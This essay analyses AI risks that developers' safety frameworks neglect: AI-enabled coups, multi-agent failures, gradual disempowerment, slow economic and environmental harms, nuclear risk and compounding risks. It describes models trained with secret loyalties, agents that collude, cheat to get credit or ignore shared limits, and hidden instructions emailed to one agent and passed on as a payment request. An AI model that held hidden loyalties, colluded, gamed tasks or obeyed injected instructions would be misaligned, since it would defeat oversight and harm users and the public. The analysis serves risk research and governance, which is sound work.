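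A small group might also use AI to seize control of a state. Today a coup needs the help of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. Suppose a plot needs 50 officials, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 cooperate is about 8 percent. If AI systems can do the work of 40 of them, the chance that the other 10 cooperate is about 60 percent.

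*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could secretly train a model to serve a particular person, and later models might inherit that loyalty. Or a few people could have sole access to AI with unmatched abilities in areas such as hacking or military planning.

Some existing safeguards would make it harder to keep a plan to create a secret loyalty hidden. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff, and for training that conflicts with the published principles for its models, which could expose such an attempt. The company also promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, to let staff report breaches anonymously, and not to use employment agreements to silence safety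 concerns.

However, most safeguards against misuse are designed to stop customers or thieves. Security that keeps out foreign spies doesn't stop an executive who has authorised access. Anthropic recognises this and recommends that the industry adopt controls that even a chief executive can't get around. But it doesn't commit to meeting those recommendations unilaterally, and its chief executive has a deciding voice on risk reports. General safeguards therefore cover only part of the risk.

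Governments are better placed than developers to deal with market power because they can block mergers, tax profits and protect workers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the survey team, acknowledges that guardrails on models may not be enough for problems of this kind. Relying on governments makes much less sense for a seizure of power, because the person who benefits might be running the government. The developer may also be the only one able to see whether someone has tampered with a model.

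A seizure of power is also hard to reverse once the people responsible control the courts, the police and the most capable AI systems. Nobody has a test that shows how much a model would help with a coup, but companies can test their own controls. For example, a company's board could let an outside team try to give a model a hidden loyalty and see whether the company notices. A company could also count the employees who can change a model's training without a second person's approval. It could require that number to be zero without estimating the probability of a coup.

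### Failures among many agents

Companies now run AI agents in groups, where one might write software while others test it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete with or check one another may collude. None of these failures requires an unusually capable agent, so developers could easily miss them if they rely on capability thresholds for individual models.

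The definition Saeri and colleagues gave their experts also includes cascading failures, in which one agent's failure sets off others. Cheating could spread this way if agents copied teammates that got credit for a task without doing it properly.

In an invented example, 2 percent of agents cheat when they work alone, but 40 percent cheat after a neighbour in their network has got away with it. A test of 200 isolated agents would find about four that cheat. In a network of 200 where half of the agents had such a neighbour, about 42 would cheat. The same model could therefore look trustworthy in a test and behave much worse in a large network.

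At these rates, a model could look trustworthy to a developer who tests agents in isolation, yet behave much worse in a large network. If 2 percent of 256 agents cheated, there would be about five cheats. If half of the agents had a cheating neighbour, Vaid's rates would give about 59. A single accepted cheat may also matter more than its direct damage suggests.

The survey's definition also covers new security weaknesses. Suppose one agent reads a company's email and another pays its bills. A criminal who can't reach the paying agent could email hidden instructions to the first agent, which might pass them on as an ordinary payment request. Testing the paying agent alone with honest requests would not reveal this weakness.

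A group can also do badly even if every agent does what its user wants. Suppose ten people share a computer server, and each has a separate agent. If one agent takes extra capacity, its user gains 10 points, but the server slows down and all ten users lose 2 points each. That agent's user is still 8 points better off. But if all ten agents take extra capacity, each user gains 10 points and loses 20, a net loss of 10.

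An agent that served all ten users would leave the extra capacity alone, but giving one agent control over a shared resource gives power to whoever controls that agent. A developer that centralised decisions to fix the capacity problem could make the concentration of power worse.

These examples don't show that groups of agents will cause a catastrophe. Most of them involve cheating, careless work or overuse of resources, which people could often correct afterwards. Correcting mistakes afterwards is a reasonable defence for an office assistant, but a weaker one for agents that run a power grid or monitor other AI systems. If several AI monitors shared a job, each might rely on the others to notice a problem.

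A developer can measure the risk from groups of AI agents by giving the same tasks to one agent and to a team and comparing how often each fails. Monitoring each agent separately can catch one that cheats, but it would probably miss a server overused by many agents whose individual actions look reasonable. Governments and standards bodies are better placed to set rules for agents from different companies, which no single developer controls, but a developer can still test groups of its own agents before selling them. A sensible first step would be to repeat existing safety tests with teams of agents and publish how the results differ.

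### Harms that build up slowly

Most frameworks are meant for disasters that happen quickly. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a study by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms. For harms that accumulate, such as effects on employment and education, it recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment, because there is more time to intervene. For widespread harms that are hard to reverse, it recommends tests and capability thresholds before release, and ways to shut a system down.

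This is a good argument against giving every slow harm a release threshold. Suppose a million people lose their jobs over five years because thousands of companies adopt dozens of different models. Delaying one of those models by a month would make almost no difference, and no test of that model could show how employers would use it. But the argument holds only if somebody monitors slow harms, and a developer that excludes them from its framework hasn't committed to doing so.

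It also assumes that a slow harm leaves enough time to respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) challenges this assumption, arguing that people could lose control of their future without a sudden takeover. In Saeri and colleagues' summary of this kind of argument, economies, states and cultures currently need people's labour, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote a government out. If AI can replace what people contribute, these checks may weaken.

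The changes could also reinforce each other, even though each step may be legal, profitable and even popular. A company that replaces its workers can spend the savings on lobbying for laws that make further replacement easier. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on individual taxpayers and has less reason to listen to them.

Suppose people do all of a country's essential work today, and their share falls by 7 percent of its current level each year. Their share would drop below 30 percent in the seventeenth year. If people lose their bargaining power at that point, and new laws and institutions need eight years to take effect, the country has to start creating them by year nine, when people still do just over half of the work. The harm is slow, but the time for an effective response could end long before most people feel powerless.

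Critics of this argument can reply that political power doesn't depend only on economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet have much influence in many democracies. People could also own shares in AI companies or tax them, and use AI to understand politics and organise better. Supporters can answer that pensioners' rights depend on institutions whose staff, soldiers and taxpayers are still human. There is little direct evidence on this central disagreement because no society has run with so little human labour.

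The survey is not well suited to settling this question. Experts considered only the years to 2030, and gradual disempowerment might do most of its damage later. Saeri and colleagues also note that experts may find catastrophic security failures easier to picture than gradual social changes. The survey could therefore underestimate these harms, although experts' general worries about AI could also inflate the figures.

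Job losses are easier to count. PPC Land quotes an expert who says that if 200 graphic designers who each earned $50,000 a year lose a year's work, the damage exceeds $1 million. The lost pay would actually be $10 million. At that rate, two million people would have to lose a year's work to reach the survey's catastrophic level of $100 billion. Losses on that scale are possible in a large economy, but lost pay overstates the total harm if customers get cheaper services or the workers find other jobs.

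The environmental estimate is similar. Only 34 experts listed environmental harm among their areas of expertise, the fewest for any risk. Their figure of 12 percent with precautions seems high if it means global ecological collapse by 2030, but is more plausible if it means financial damage. Suppose data centres use an extra 500 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, each megawatt-hour emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and each tonne does $200 of damage. The damage would be $40 billion a year, and the cumulative total would pass $100 billion in the third year even if no ecosystem collapsed.

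The argument that governments are better placed to act largely holds for environmental harm. They can tax emissions, require cleaner power and refuse permission for data centres. Electricity meters already measure the main cause, and evaluating a model's abilities would add nothing. Much of this also applies to unemployment, where taxes, benefits and labour law can do far more than a filter on a chatbot.

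Governments are better placed to respond, but they may not be ready. The World Internet Conference examined published arrangements in 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent (at most seven) had reasonably stable systems for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Such systems may also miss harms that never produce an identifiable incident. Developers have information that would help, including which tasks customers are handing over to AI and how fast this is changing. They could commit to publishing it regularly without claiming that they can solve unemployment.

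Some of these harms are easier to reverse than others. A government can compensate and retrain workers, but it can't easily restore an extinct species. Gradual disempowerment is the hardest to reverse because it weakens the means people would use to reverse it. Developers and governments therefore need to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a fall in the share of public decisions that a person can still overrule.

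### Nuclear and radiological weapons

Nuclear risk only partly meets the definition of neglect. Google's CBRN threshold includes it, while OpenAI studies it as a Research Category and trains its models to refuse dangerous questions. According to its published version history, Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop CBRN weapons. Eleven months later, version 3.0 of its policy kept only chemical and biological weapons. The survey can't show whether experts would object, because it groups nuclear weapons with cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and several other threats.

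There is a strong case that governments are better placed here, because they control the fissile material and secret information that OpenAI cited as obstacles. A terrorist group with excellent instructions still can't build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, so controls on materials guard against this route to harm however capable the model is.

Developers can measure nuclear risks despite the secrecy around nuclear weapons. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a filter it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to distinguish dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. A company can therefore work with people who know the secrets without learning all of them. This makes it harder to justify leaving nuclear weapons out of a framework by saying that nobody can test for them. Secrecy is still a good reason, though, to let a government run the most sensitive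 tests.

The defence is weaker when the user is a state. A state may already have fissile material and laboratories but lack experienced engineers, and a model might fill that gap. Anthropic names weapons development among the fields where automated research could threaten international security, but for now it limits its evaluations to AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war without helping anyone build a bomb. It might give a false warning of an attack, help hackers interfere with military communications, or leave leaders less time to decide. In a hypothetical example, the yearly chance of a nuclear war is 0.5 percent and a war would kill 50 million people, which gives 250,000 expected deaths a year. If AI raised that chance by a twentieth, to 0.525 percent, it would add 12,500 expected deaths a year. An extra one-in-100,000 yearly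 chance of a terrorist bomb that kills 100,000 people would add one expected death a year.

Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why a test of bomb-making knowledge could miss most of the nuclear risk. Developers' CBRN thresholds cover help with making or using weapons, not the stability of nuclear deterrence. The World Internet Conference excludes military uses from its study. Only governments can decide how much their nuclear forces rely on AI, but a developer that sells to the military can still refuse certain uses or set conditions for them, and could state these limits in its framework.

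Radiological weapons are a more reasonable omission. An attack could cause panic and require an expensive clean-up, but authorities can evacuate an area and decontaminate much of it. These are the only CBRN weapons for which reversibility is a strong reason to give the risk lower priority, and it may be enough for a developer to train its models to refuse dangerous questions.

### Risks that are worse together

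Developers usually test for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control separately, with different specialists for each. Separate tests can miss a disaster in which one harm weakens the response to another. Suppose an engineered disease would kill a million people if nobody responded, but vaccines and public health advice would prevent 90 percent of those deaths, leaving 100,000. If a disinformation campaign made the response half as effective, the response would prevent only 45 percent of the deaths, and 550,000 people would die.

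The campaign might have killed almost nobody by itself, so an evaluator who examined it alone would give it a low rating. One who examined only the disease would expect 100,000 deaths, and neither assessment would include the other 450,000. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals or the power grid could have the same effect as the campaign.

Surveys also have trouble with risks that interact. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their 24 risks do, for example when disinformation reduces trust in institutions, but the experts had to rate each one separately. Rating every combination as well would be impractical, since 24 risks make 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. It would be much easier for a company with a shorter list. The four dangers in Anthropic's policy make only six pairs, and the policy already requires an overall assessment of risk in which the company could discuss those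 pairs.

General safeguards work better here than in most of the other cases. Strong protection against theft keeps a criminal from using a stolen model for any part of a combined attack, and closing a dangerous user's account stops all of that user's projects. The thresholds for automated research also address one important combination, since faster AI research could worsen the other dangers.

These safeguards don't work as well when an attacker uses different companies' models for different parts of an attack. A group might use one developer's model to plan the release of a pathogen and another's to write propaganda, so neither company would see the whole plan. Accounts that look only mildly suspicious on their own might be alarming when viewed together. Developers would need to share warnings, and somebody would need the authority to act on them.

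Governments are well placed to do this because they already plan for emergencies that affect hospitals, communications and transport at once. But the World Internet Conference found that the lack of cross-border information sharing about risks and the lack of joint exercises were among the most evident gaps in the countries it studied. Developers could join such exercises and describe what their models can do. The most useful scenarios to start with are those in which one harm disables the response to another, because a company that expects people to repair a harm after release relies on that response.
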